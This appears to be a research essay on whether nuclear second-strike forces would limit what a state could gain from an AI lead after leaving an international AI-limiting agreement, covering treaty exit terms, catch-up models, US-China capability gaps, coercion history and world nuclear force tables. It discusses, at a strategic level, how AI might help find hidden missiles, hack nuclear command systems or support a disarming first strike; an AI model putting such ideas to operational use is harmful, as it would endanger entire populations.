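# Would nuclear deterrence limit what a state could gain from an AI lead after leaving an AI agreement?

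## What lead could a state gain by leaving an AI agreement, and what is a second strike?

Suppose the United States and China have signed an agreement that limits how far either may develop artificial intelligence. After two years, one of them announces that it is leaving. It still has its data centres, and it goes back to using them to build more capable systems at full speed, while the other government keeps to the limits and debates how to respond. Some months later, the state that left has far more capable AI than its rival. It could use that AI to design weapons, search sensor data for hidden missiles or break into military networks. The rival still has a nuclear force designed to hit back even after a surprise attack, and the question is how well that force would still deter the state that left.

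No agreement between states to limit AI development exists yet, although researchers have drafted several. Exit means that a state withdraws from such an agreement or openly abandons it. An AI lead is how many calendar months one state's best AI systems are ahead of a rival's. A state has a decisive advantage if it can impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, without suffering damage it finds unacceptable. A state could dominate world markets and win every conventional battle and still lack a decisive advantage, if a rival could destroy its cities in response.

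### Deterrence and the forces behind it

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from acting by convincing it that the losses would be too great, success too uncertain or the punishment too severe. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained it roughly this way on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In their account, nuclear deterrence depends on the second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already absorbed a nuclear attack. As long as each of two powers can retaliate with damage the other finds unacceptable, striking first would be suicidal.

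So the size of an arsenal matters less than how much of it would still work after an attack. Strategists call this survivability, and the term also covers the systems that command the weapons. Counterforce means targeting an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A counterforce attack meant to leave the enemy unable to retaliate effectively is a disarming first strike.

Nuclear forces come in three main kinds, which survive attack in different ways. Ballistic missile submarines carry long-range missiles and stay hidden at sea, often for months. Land-based missiles sit in silos, which are underground shafts hardened against blast, or on mobile launchers, which are large trucks that survive by moving and hiding. Bombers can take off before an attack lands and turn back if the alarm proves false, but they are easy targets on the ground. The United States keeps all three kinds but has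 no mobile launchers because, as Winter-Levy put it, driving nuclear missiles around American roads seemed politically unviable. Russia and China do use mobile launchers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Having several kinds of forces helps protect them, because a method for finding submarines would not help an attacker find a truck in a tunnel.

### How a state would leave

How large a lead a state could gain depends a good deal on how it leaves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed draft treaties. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to work on superintelligence. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computation used to train any AI system, restrict research, and move AI chips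 into monitored facilities. Monitoring would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Article XV of their draft lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The wording is close to that of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The party must give 12 months' notice. During that time, under supervision, it must send its monitored chips and advanced chip-making equipment out of the country or disable them permanently, so that others can certify it will be unable to build dangerous systems afterwards. Even then, it remains exposed to what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on AI hardware.

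A state that kept to these terms would leave with no lead and no means of building one. The exit that matters for nuclear strategy is therefore one that breaks the terms, with the state keeping its chips and using them for training again. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They also accept that a state could break out faster under a treaty that leaves chips in operation than under one that scraps them. If the world decommissioned its AI chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. Stronger safeguards are possible, such as switches that let each side permanently shut down the other's clusters, but the draft doesn't include them.

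Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a different danger and arrives at a much shorter notice period of four months. In this scenario, a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begins to build the facilities for them. The signatories need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale AI data centre is 12 months, but the fastest completed build of a frontier facility took around four. A signatory that had to give a year's notice could be overtaken while it waited, which is why Finke chooses four months. That is short for an international agreement but not unprecedented, since it falls at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier survey. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the Outer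 Space Treaty requires a year. Finke adds that the figure would have to change if construction times did.

The 12 months therefore protect the states that stay, and the four months protect the state that leaves. The length of a lead depends on whether the leaving state honours its notice period. If it does, its rivals can use that time to prepare their own programmes, and a rival that restarts on the day the notice expires loses very little. If it does not, every month its rivals spend noticing, deciding what to do and restarting adds to its lead. As a rough rule, the lead after exit equals the lead the state already had, plus the months in which it develops AI while the others are paused, plus anything it gains later by being faster.

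### The existing gap between the United States and China

The United States would probably start with a lead of four to nine months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Finke also uses a gap of about seven months. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

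Estimates made during 2026 scatter around the same figures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July, DW (2026) described China as lagging by just a few months. By late November the mood had turned again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a possible gap of up to nine months, with export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation both weighing on Chinese laboratories. (Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.)

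The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks to compare the best closed models with open ones, which anyone can download and which many Chinese companies release. The open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks. They were eight to ten months behind on private ones, which are probably a better guide to real ability because developers cannot see the questions and train for them. Kimi K3 shows the same pattern. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) looks at 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published and finds that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But on tests of hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the most recent frontier models. The hacking result is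 more relevant to concerns about nuclear command systems.

These figures all describe two countries developing AI at full speed, each able to watch the other. An agreement changes both conditions. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that for anyone planning to slow down, the useful number is how much the gap would widen or narrow if the United States slowed. That depends on how much of China's capability comes from its own chips, talent and data, and how much comes from American work through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and similar means.

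### Catch-up time, and why a pause shortens it

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds this distinction into a model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Gan supposes that a leader and a follower have both agreed to pause, and asks how long the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen position if it secretly resumed work. The same calculation applies if a state left the agreement openly, provided its rival stayed paused.

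Capability in the model runs on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower moves up this scale in two ways. Its own research adds some amount each month. Diffusion, the transfer of knowledge from the leader, closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. In the simplest version, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed *a*, the gap when the leader stops is *G*, and diffusion closes a share *δ* of the gap each month, the catch-up time is

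*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*, where *u* = *δG* / *a*.

*u* is the ratio of the progress a follower gets from diffusion to the progress it makes alone, measured at the moment the leader halts. When *u* is close to zero, a follower six months behind needs about six months to catch up. When *u* is large, it needs much longer, because diffusion shrinks as the gap closes, leaving only the follower's own slow progress. At a *u* of about 3.9, where diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress, the same follower needs 12 months. Gan's fuller version, in which research speeds up as AI improves, gives nearly the same share, 81 percent.

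The agreement in the model freezes capability during the pause, but the supply of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that the stock of computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity, because of diminishing returns, doubles only once a year. A follower that breaks out after a year of compliance therefore starts from the same position with twice the research capacity, and its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.61. After two years, it falls to 5.74 months. Nothing visible changes in the meantime, since neither side has a better AI system than when it signed. A treaty that also capped the number of chips in data centres, an option discussed in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), would slow this fall in catch-up time.

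These numbers, including the 81 percent, are outputs of an illustrative calibration rather than measurements, and the decimals suggest more precision than the model has. Gan fits the model to a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The direction of the effect deserves more trust than its size. As long as computing power accumulates during a pause, the time from exit to parity shrinks.

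How quickly a follower catches up depends on how much progress it can make on its own and how much it must borrow from the leader. At the start of the pause, a follower that was still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, and needed no diffusion, would take 4.4 months to catch up. Chinese companies today have far less computing power than their American competitors. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. A leader can also slow a follower by guarding its secrets. In Gan's calibration, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

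A state that is behind in AI could overtake the leader by leaving an agreement and still lose the lead later. Gan models a case in which the follower breaks out on the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader stays paused throughout. The follower passes the leader during the pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody left to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace. Breaking out would therefore benefit the weaker side only if it could gain something from a temporary lead before the other side recovered.

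### How long a lead would have to be

If two states have the same capability and computing power, whichever resumes development first is ahead at once, but it must get a certain distance ahead before its lead is decisive. Gan takes this distance as an input rather than deriving it, and measures it as the progress that full-speed development would make in a given number of months from the bottom of the scale. Gan then calculates how quickly a state that broke out could cover that distance. The table shows some of the results beside the catch-up times.

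| Months of pause before the breakout | Follower six months behind draws level | Same, with the leader's computing power and no diffusion | Equal states: breakout gains "12 months" of progress | Equal states: breakout gains "18 months" of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 2.37 | 7.02 | 11.24 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.22 | 3.86 | 6.52 |

After a two-year pause, then, a state could make what was once a year's progress in under four months. Gan uses these times to judge whether an agreement can hold. Under the paper's assumed payoffs and monitoring costs, it can hold only while states have at least 6.89 months to respond. If a lead of six months' progress were decisive, equal states could never sustain the agreement. If a decisive lead required 12 months' progress, they could sustain it for about a year, and if it required 18, for nearly two years.

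Much depends on that assumed distance, and nuclear weapons could make it much longer than any of the values Gan tries. If a state that is a year behind can still destroy the leader's cities, a year's lead is not decisive in the sense defined above, though it may be useful in other ways. The lead may be decisive if a year is enough to find the rival's missiles or stop its commanders from giving orders. Gan's model does not include nuclear forces, so it cannot show whether a year would be enough.

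### Months of lead and gaps in capability

Another drawback of counting in months is that the amount of progress made in a month can vary. Epoch AI reports how far downloadable models trail the best closed models in both months and points on its index, and so far the two measures have moved roughly together. Its earlier estimate was three months, or about 7 points, roughly the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. For the period since January 2026, its estimate is four months and 8 points, similar to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

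If progress sped up, the same lag in time would become a larger gap in capability, and there is evidence that AI research is already accelerating. On Gan's scale, a leader at full speed takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1, with about 15 months spent on the first half of the distance and only three on the second. A follower that retraces the leader's path exactly six months late would trail by about 0.06 when the leader is at 0. When the leader reaches 1, the follower would be at about 0.3 according to Gan's equation. The gap would then be 0.7, about twelve times as large, even though the lag is still six months.

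Aarne and Petrie describe how an AI lead could become a strategic advantage. Better AI helps its owner develop still better AI and other technologies, so laggards may find it practically impossible to catch up while the growth continues. They raise the possibility that this process could go far enough to undermine nuclear deterrents. If progress levelled off instead, a lead of the same length would give less and less of an advantage.

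A pause distorts calendar measurements of the lag in the opposite direction. Gan defines the lag as the time since the leader was where the follower is now. By that definition, a two-year mutual pause turns a six-month lag into a 30-month one, even if neither side does anything. It makes more sense to count only months of active development.

In the opening case, if the United States left with a seven-month lead and China took four months to restart, the American lead would be roughly 11 months. If China took a year to restart, the lead would be closer to 19 months. If China left, it would start behind. On Gan's numbers, it would gain no lead unless the United States stayed paused for about six to 12 months, and that lead would last only until American development recovered. These estimates leave out any difference in development speed after the restart, which could widen or narrow the lead.

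### Three ways to defeat a second strike

A lead of that size would be decisive against a nuclear-armed rival only if the leading state removed the rival's ability to retaliate, or weakened that ability enough to stop fearing retaliation. Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe three ways to do this.

A state with an AI lead could destroy its rival's nuclear forces in a disarming first strike, which strategists have called "splendid" when it is complete. The attacker has to know where all the rival's nuclear weapons are, including those on moving submarines and launchers, and hit them before they can be fired. AI might help most with finding the weapons, by combining faint signals from many sensors to locate them precisely enough to target.

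An attacker could prevent retaliation by blocking the order to launch. Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, command posts, communications and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack and order nuclear use. If an attacker disabled enough of it, the rival's missile crews might receive no valid order, even if their missiles were undamaged. The concern about AI here is mainly that it could help an attacker carry out cyber attacks on these systems.

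A state could also intercept its rival's missiles after launch. If its defences were strong enough that it expected to stop them, the threat of retaliation would no longer be credible. AI could help design interceptors and track warheads in flight, but someone would still have to build and deploy the interceptors.

A state could combine these three methods. Missile defences that would fail against a full arsenal might stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, and a disrupted command system might launch those few late or not at all. None of the three would then have to work perfectly, but all of them would have to be ready at the same time, within the months that the state's lead lasted.

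## What would the threat of nuclear retaliation stop a leading state from doing?

If all three methods fail, the rival can still destroy some of the leading state's cities. But the leading state has better AI, and in time it may also have a larger economy and a stronger conventional army. What it could gain from these advantages depends on which demands its rival would risk a nuclear war to resist.

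### Resolve and the limit on coercion

Lalwani and Winter-Levy think the threat of retaliation would protect whatever the rival values most. They argue this in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025), first published in Foreign Affairs, and in their 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.

Their argument starts from the second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state with this ability can hurt its opponent however badly the fighting goes, so a dispute between two such states is settled by which will run the higher risk of nuclear escalation, not by which wins battles. That depends largely on which cares more about the outcome. Winter-Levy calls this a balance of nerves, as opposed to a balance of power. States care most about their territory and the survival of their government, so they will run the greatest risks to protect them, and an opponent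 that pushes too hard may start a nuclear war. This limits what even a richer or better-armed opponent can gain through coercion, and AI would remove that limit only by removing the other state's ability to retaliate.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, applies an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis to AI in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). As Fearon reads Schelling, nuclear weapons transformed politics because a state could now destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Until then, a state's safety had depended on the size of its forces, and so on its population, economy and allies. Fearon compares an intense conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide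 the outcome. He compares one between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, and it may prevail if it cares more about the outcome.

*Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* (Acton and Panda, 2026) cites Jervis's 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* as a classic of the school that believes nobody can win a nuclear war. If that is right, extra warheads add little to a state's power once it can retaliate. American strategy rests partly on the opposite premise, that a state can limit the damage it suffers enough to win.

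If the United States left the agreement and used its AI lead to take export markets from China, Beijing would be very unlikely to threaten nuclear war, and nobody would believe it if it did. If Washington demanded that the Communist Party give up power, the threat would be easy to believe. Many of the demands a leading state might really make, for example over Taiwan or a disputed reef, fall between these two, and the effect of deterrence on them is harder to predict. A state will run nuclear risks over an issue it cares about enough, but nobody can measure how much is enough before a crisis.

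### The claim that AI could bring a monopoly on power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that nuclear weapons would not hold back a state with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. In this view, AI takes over most AI research, and even a small initial lead keeps growing. The leading state then uses its AI to invent and mass-produce weapons until it can disarm its rivals cheaply. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI progress accelerated rapidly, because AI could go from roughly human level to well above it in that time. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), he expected better sensors to find the rival's nuclear weapons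 and billions of tiny drones to disable them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance and leave every rival at the leading state's mercy. The paper compares a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but the Aztecs could not destroy Spanish cities, so the comparison leaves out the threat that a nuclear-armed rival poses.

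Lalwani and Winter-Levy could accept most of what Hendrycks and his co-authors mean by subnuclear dominance. The main dispute is over the monopoly. But some weapons described as subnuclear may still provoke a nuclear response. One example in *Superintelligence Strategy* is a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. According to Acton and Panda, the United States intends its nuclear weapons to deter non-nuclear attacks too, if they threaten its vital interests or those of its allies, and the other nuclear powers have broadly similar policies. A state that openly used such a cyberweapon against a nuclear power would be gambling that the victim wouldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons.

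Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, name several conditions that would have to hold for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to improve extremely fast or in a sudden jump, since other states could match a gradual improvement with projects of their own. Rivals would have to fail to interfere in time, because a state that saw early on where a project was heading could attack it or coerce its owner. The AI would also have to undermine nuclear deterrents, so that a rival could no longer credibly threaten retaliation. Katzke and Futerman assume these conditions, without arguing that they hold, to show that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous even if its advocates were right about the military advantage.

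A state that left an agreement would have less need of a sudden jump in AI capability to gain a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that gradual progress could also produce such an advantage if a single state developed superintelligence unimpeded, but they think this unlikely because other states would be working on it too. An agreement, however, would keep those states from competing for as long as they complied. But rivals might find it easier to interfere with the leading state's work, since they would know where the monitored chips were. Neither change would affect a rival's nuclear forces, which the leading state would still have to overcome.

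Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that anyone can work out in advance whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent. They suggest that people who speculate about how it might do so could be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon argues that it is more productive to ask what even a superintelligence would struggle to do, because if we assume AI could have any power consistent with the laws of physics, the only rational policy is to destroy all such work immediately. He makes an exception for AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, to which he has no answer. Fearon's approach seems more useful for a lead of some months, because the leading state has to turn the AI's inventions into working weapons before its rivals catch up, however clever those inventions are.

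### Evidence from past coercion

People who expect deterrence to hold most often cite North Korea. It has about 7 percent of America's population, and the American economy is almost a thousand times as large. Fearon points out that before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been basically helpless against a determined major power unless another one protected it. Today North Korea can deter an invasion without an ally's help, and American superiority in wealth, soldiers and warheads has not stopped its weapons programme. It is imperfect evidence for nuclear deterrence, though, because North Korea is close enough to Seoul to bombard it with conventional missiles, so any invasion would risk serious damage even without nuclear weapons. The United States also failed to stop the programme before it produced a bomb, when there was no nuclear retaliation to fear.

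The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States struggles to get its way with Russia. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy explained that Russia can always answer pressure on a vital issue with moves that raise the risk of nuclear escalation or a nuclear accident. The war in Ukraine only partly supports this. Acton and Panda think Russia's arsenal probably contributed to American reluctance to let Ukraine into NATO. But it didn't keep Ukraine in Russia's sphere of influence. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has kept trying to retake the regions Russia annexed, despite Vladimir Putin's threats to defend them with nuclear weapons, and it even seized some territory in Russia's Kursk region. So violating a nuclear power's territory doesn't automatically trigger nuclear retaliation. Russia could lose part of a border region without fearing for its survival, and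 a leading state might conclude that it too could take more from a nuclear power than deterrence theory suggests.

Nuclear weapons are even less useful for winning concessions than for protecting what a state already has. North Korea used its programme as leverage in more than twenty years of stop-start negotiations with the United States. Acton and Panda say it won limited concessions, such as energy aid, but no broader political settlement. They find that the political benefits go mainly to states that are otherwise weak. China's first bombs gave the United States a reason to improve relations in the 1960s, but China's influence today rests on its economy, diplomacy and conventional forces. Threats to use nuclear weapons are most obviously credible when a state's existence is in danger. This protection is narrow, but it covers the demands that only a state with a decisive advantage could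 make.

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, the United States was the only nuclear power, but it neither dictated terms to the Soviet Union nor prevented the Soviet bomb. Winter-Levy's explanation is that American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. The case isn't evidence about nuclear deterrence, since the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. It does suggest that a state may leave an advantage unused, although the American advantage was limited because the United States had few bombs and the Soviet Union had a large army in the middle of Europe. Hendrycks and colleagues recall, however, that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a staunch pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's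 nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy also point to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States had overwhelming technological superiority but failed to gain political control over opponents without nuclear weapons. This is a fair warning against equating technology with power. But those defeats owed a good deal to the lives and money spent holding hostile territory with American soldiers, and machines might reduce both. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI surveillance could sustain an unshakable totalitarian regime.

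All this evidence is thin. Acton and Panda, writing about nuclear strategy more broadly, note that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for more than eighty years and that few crises have made it plausible that anyone would. The cases provide stronger support for the claim that nuclear weapons help deter conquest than for any precise limit on what a much stronger state could demand.

### What a leading state could do anyway

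The threat of nuclear retaliation wouldn't stop the leading state from developing AI. The state could train better systems, use them to build still better ones and sell their services around the world without attacking anyone. Its economy might also grow much faster than its rivals'. Fearon argues that even massive economic growth would give it no meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed adversary, because it still couldn't safely seize that adversary's territory. But if its lead lasted long enough, it could use its new wealth to weaken the adversary's deterrent. Aschenbrenner imagined robot factories turning out thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

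A rival can also lose its standing without losing a war. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, counts China as near-totally disempowered if either the Communist Party falls from power or China stops being a great power. Nuclear weapons protect well against an invasion to topple the Party, but they do little to prevent a gradual loss of trade, scientific standing and allies, because at no single moment would a threat of nuclear war make sense. Russia is already in a somewhat similar position. It is secure against invasion by the United States, but arms control is perhaps the only area in which Washington treats it as an equal.

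States without nuclear weapons would have the most to fear from a leading state. Goldstein and Salib explain that American nuclear weapons did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine because the stakes for Americans were too low to risk a Russian nuclear strike in return. By convention, nuclear powers neither use nor threaten to use nuclear weapons in proxy wars, so the side with stronger conventional forces can generally expect to win. A state with a large AI lead could start such wars without fear of nuclear retaliation. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but would lose "the power to police the globe". It could not, for example, credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

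Fearon agrees that the first states to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AI would favour defenders once several states had it, because attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire. But during a lead, the defender's AI would be worse than the attacker's.

Small gains could add up. A leading state might occupy a reef, then inspect ships passing near it, then insist that a neighbour close a foreign base. No single step would be worth a nuclear war to the rival, which would have to choose each time between giving up a little more and risking one. The leading state would also be taking a risk, because it could not know in advance which step its rival would refuse to accept, and a clash between conventional forces might escalate further than either government intended.

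A leading state could also avoid retaliation by acting covertly, because its target can punish only an attacker it can identify. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, makes this point about cyber attacks, sabotage and assassination. Rendall and colleagues add that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. Propaganda is even harder to answer with a nuclear threat. Fearon expects AI to make influence campaigns more effective at spreading distrust, though he considers it fanciful that AI could persuade huge majorities of whatever its owner wanted. States have tried before to coerce nuclear-armed opponents through sanctions, information operations and cyber operations, but Winter-Levy describes the record as extremely mixed, and such methods may be better at weakening a nuclear power than at coercing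 it.

### Threatening nuclear war over the AI programme itself

If the danger comes from AI development, a threatened state might try to stop it by threatening nuclear war, or by sabotage, which carries less risk. A second-strike threat is meant to deter an attack, but this threat would have to compel the leading state to stop something it is already doing. Schelling drew this distinction and thought compelling was usually harder. A state that has just left an agreement in order to build better AI presumably cares a lot about the project, so the threatened state can't count on having the greater resolve.

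Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that appears harmless, and policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Still, Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war to prevent a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The comparison with Cuba is limited because the United States had photographs of the missile sites in 1962 and demanded the removal of specific weapons, while a data centre would look much the same after its AI became dangerous.

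That lack of a clear line is one of several reasons Delaney gives for doubting that China would act against an American programme. The United States could expand its computing capacity gradually, without giving China an obvious moment to intervene. China would fear escalation, and it might expect to catch up anyway. The United States might also assume that China was bluffing, since many of China's past "final warnings" led to little action. But a vague threat can still deter. Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, and that probably makes them more careful. China could also start with cyber attacks and minor sabotage and escalate from there, which would show that it was serious while leaving time to negotiate.

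Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment. If it did, he sees about a 60 percent chance that it would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if it took such action, about a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, and they cover everything from cyber attacks to nuclear strikes. Delaney considers the nuclear options far less likely than the milder ones, so the chance that China would halt the programme by nuclear means is presumably much lower than 25 percent.

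An agreement would make such threats somewhat more believable. Every party would already have accepted a cap on computation, and a government could point to the day a rival exceeded it. The parties could also say in advance how they would respond to a breach, as Scher and colleagues do in their draft agreement. But a breach would prove only bad faith, not that the state that left was about to become invincible, and it is hard to see a government starting a nuclear war over any lesser threat.

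Timing makes this worse, because the threatened state would have to act while its evidence was weakest. Katzke and Futerman note that an attack would have to come before the superintelligence was finished, since afterwards the attacker's deterrent might no longer work. Winter-Levy points out on 80,000 Hours that governments know what nuclear war looks like, but nobody knows what life under a rival's AI supremacy would be like, or whether it would be so bad.

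Nuclear weapons might matter mainly as a threat that discourages escalation. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state might launch a limited attack on a rival's AI programme, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons, and hope to contain the war that followed. The attacker's nuclear forces would give the rival a strong reason to limit its response.

### Which state leaves, and whom the remaining arsenals protect

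If the United States left the agreement, it would face the nuclear forces of both China and Russia. Acton and Panda cite American estimates that China had a little over 600 warheads in 2024 and was on track for more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States has about 1,800 deployed warheads and nearly 2,000 in storage, and Russia's arsenal is probably a few hundred warheads larger. Russia's weapons would matter even if it had never joined the agreement, because a decisive advantage has to hold against every nuclear-armed rival. If the United States could disarm China but not Russia, Russia could still retaliate against American cities.

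The two countries might also react differently to an American exit. China could restart its own AI programme and hope to catch up. Russia has no comparable programme, and Delaney thinks it may therefore have more reason to attack someone else's.

If China left, it would start behind in AI and face a much larger American arsenal, as well as British and French forces. The United States also promises to defend more than thirty allies, mostly in Europe and Asia, with nuclear weapons if necessary. In principle, this promise gives Japan and Germany some of the same protection against coercion that the United States has, but it depends on whether an American president would risk American cities for them. Acton and Panda describe the current doubts about that commitment as unprecedented, and think allies who conclude that the United States would not fight a nuclear war on their behalf are being rational.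 A Chinese AI lead would probably deepen those doubts. If it made Japan harder to defend with conventional forces, Japan would depend more on the nuclear promise.

If the United States left the agreement, its security guarantees would do little to protect its allies, because it would be the state with the lead. Most allies don't expect the United States to attack them, but Acton and Panda note that its president recently threatened Danish territory. France has begun to offer its neighbours some protection under a policy of "forward deterrence", though without the nuclear sharing and consultation that come with American guarantees. Allies might also build their own nuclear weapons, and interest in doing so is higher than at any time since the Cold War. Each new arsenal would be another for the leading state to overcome. However, a country starting from scratch would probably struggle to build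 an arsenal that could survive an attack during a lead of 11 to 19 months.

Most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that promises to use them on their behalf. If a leading state put pressure on Indonesia or Nigeria after they had signed the agreement, their independence would depend on that state's restraint, or on another nuclear power deciding that protecting them was worth the risk.

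## How complete would a disarming first strike have to be?

If a leading state wanted more than its nuclear-armed rivals would concede under pressure, it would have to disarm them first. The difficulty would depend on what weapons the rivals have, where those weapons are when the attack comes, and how many surviving weapons the attacker could tolerate.

### The forces an attacker would face

Most of the estimates in the table are for January 2026 and come from Kristensen and Korda (2026), *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The number of American submarines at sea comes from *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, and the split of Russia's land-based missiles between trucks and silos comes from *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*. Both belong to a series by Kristensen's team at the Federation of American Scientists.

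| | Usable warheads | Of these, deployed | Missile submarines | Submarines at sea | Mobile launchers | Silos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 14 | 8 to 10 | 0 | 450 (400 loaded) |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 13 | at most 11 | 198 | 126 |
| China | 620 | perhaps 34 | 6 | about 1 | 132, plus 300 of shorter range | about 340 |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4 | at most 3 | 0 | 0 |

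Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and the rest are in storage. For Russia and France, the number at sea is an upper limit because it includes every boat not in a long refit, and fewer boats would normally be on patrol. China's 300 shorter-range launchers can fire nuclear or conventional missiles, and Kristensen and Korda think about a third have a nuclear role. All these figures are uncertain, and governments publish less than they used to.

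New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The treaty had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. (The table shows more because the treaty counted each bomber as a single warhead.) Just before it lapsed, *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) warned that the two countries could add hundreds of warheads within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia could deploy up to 60 percent more warheads. Russia could arm its bombers in hours or days, but filling its submarines could take months and refitting its land-based missiles could take several years. For now, Russia says it will keep to the old limits.

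Most of the extra warheads would go onto existing missiles. These would not give an attacker more targets to destroy, but each missile that survived a first strike could do more damage. Russia's newer submarines, for example, probably carry 64 warheads each and have room for 96.

### Small arsenals and large ones

Britain would be the simplest country to disarm. It keeps one submarine at sea with about 40 warheads, and the other three are usually in port or under repair. Most of the difficulty for an attacker would be finding the submarine at sea. Against Russia, an attacker would need separate methods for silos, missile trucks, submarines and bombers.

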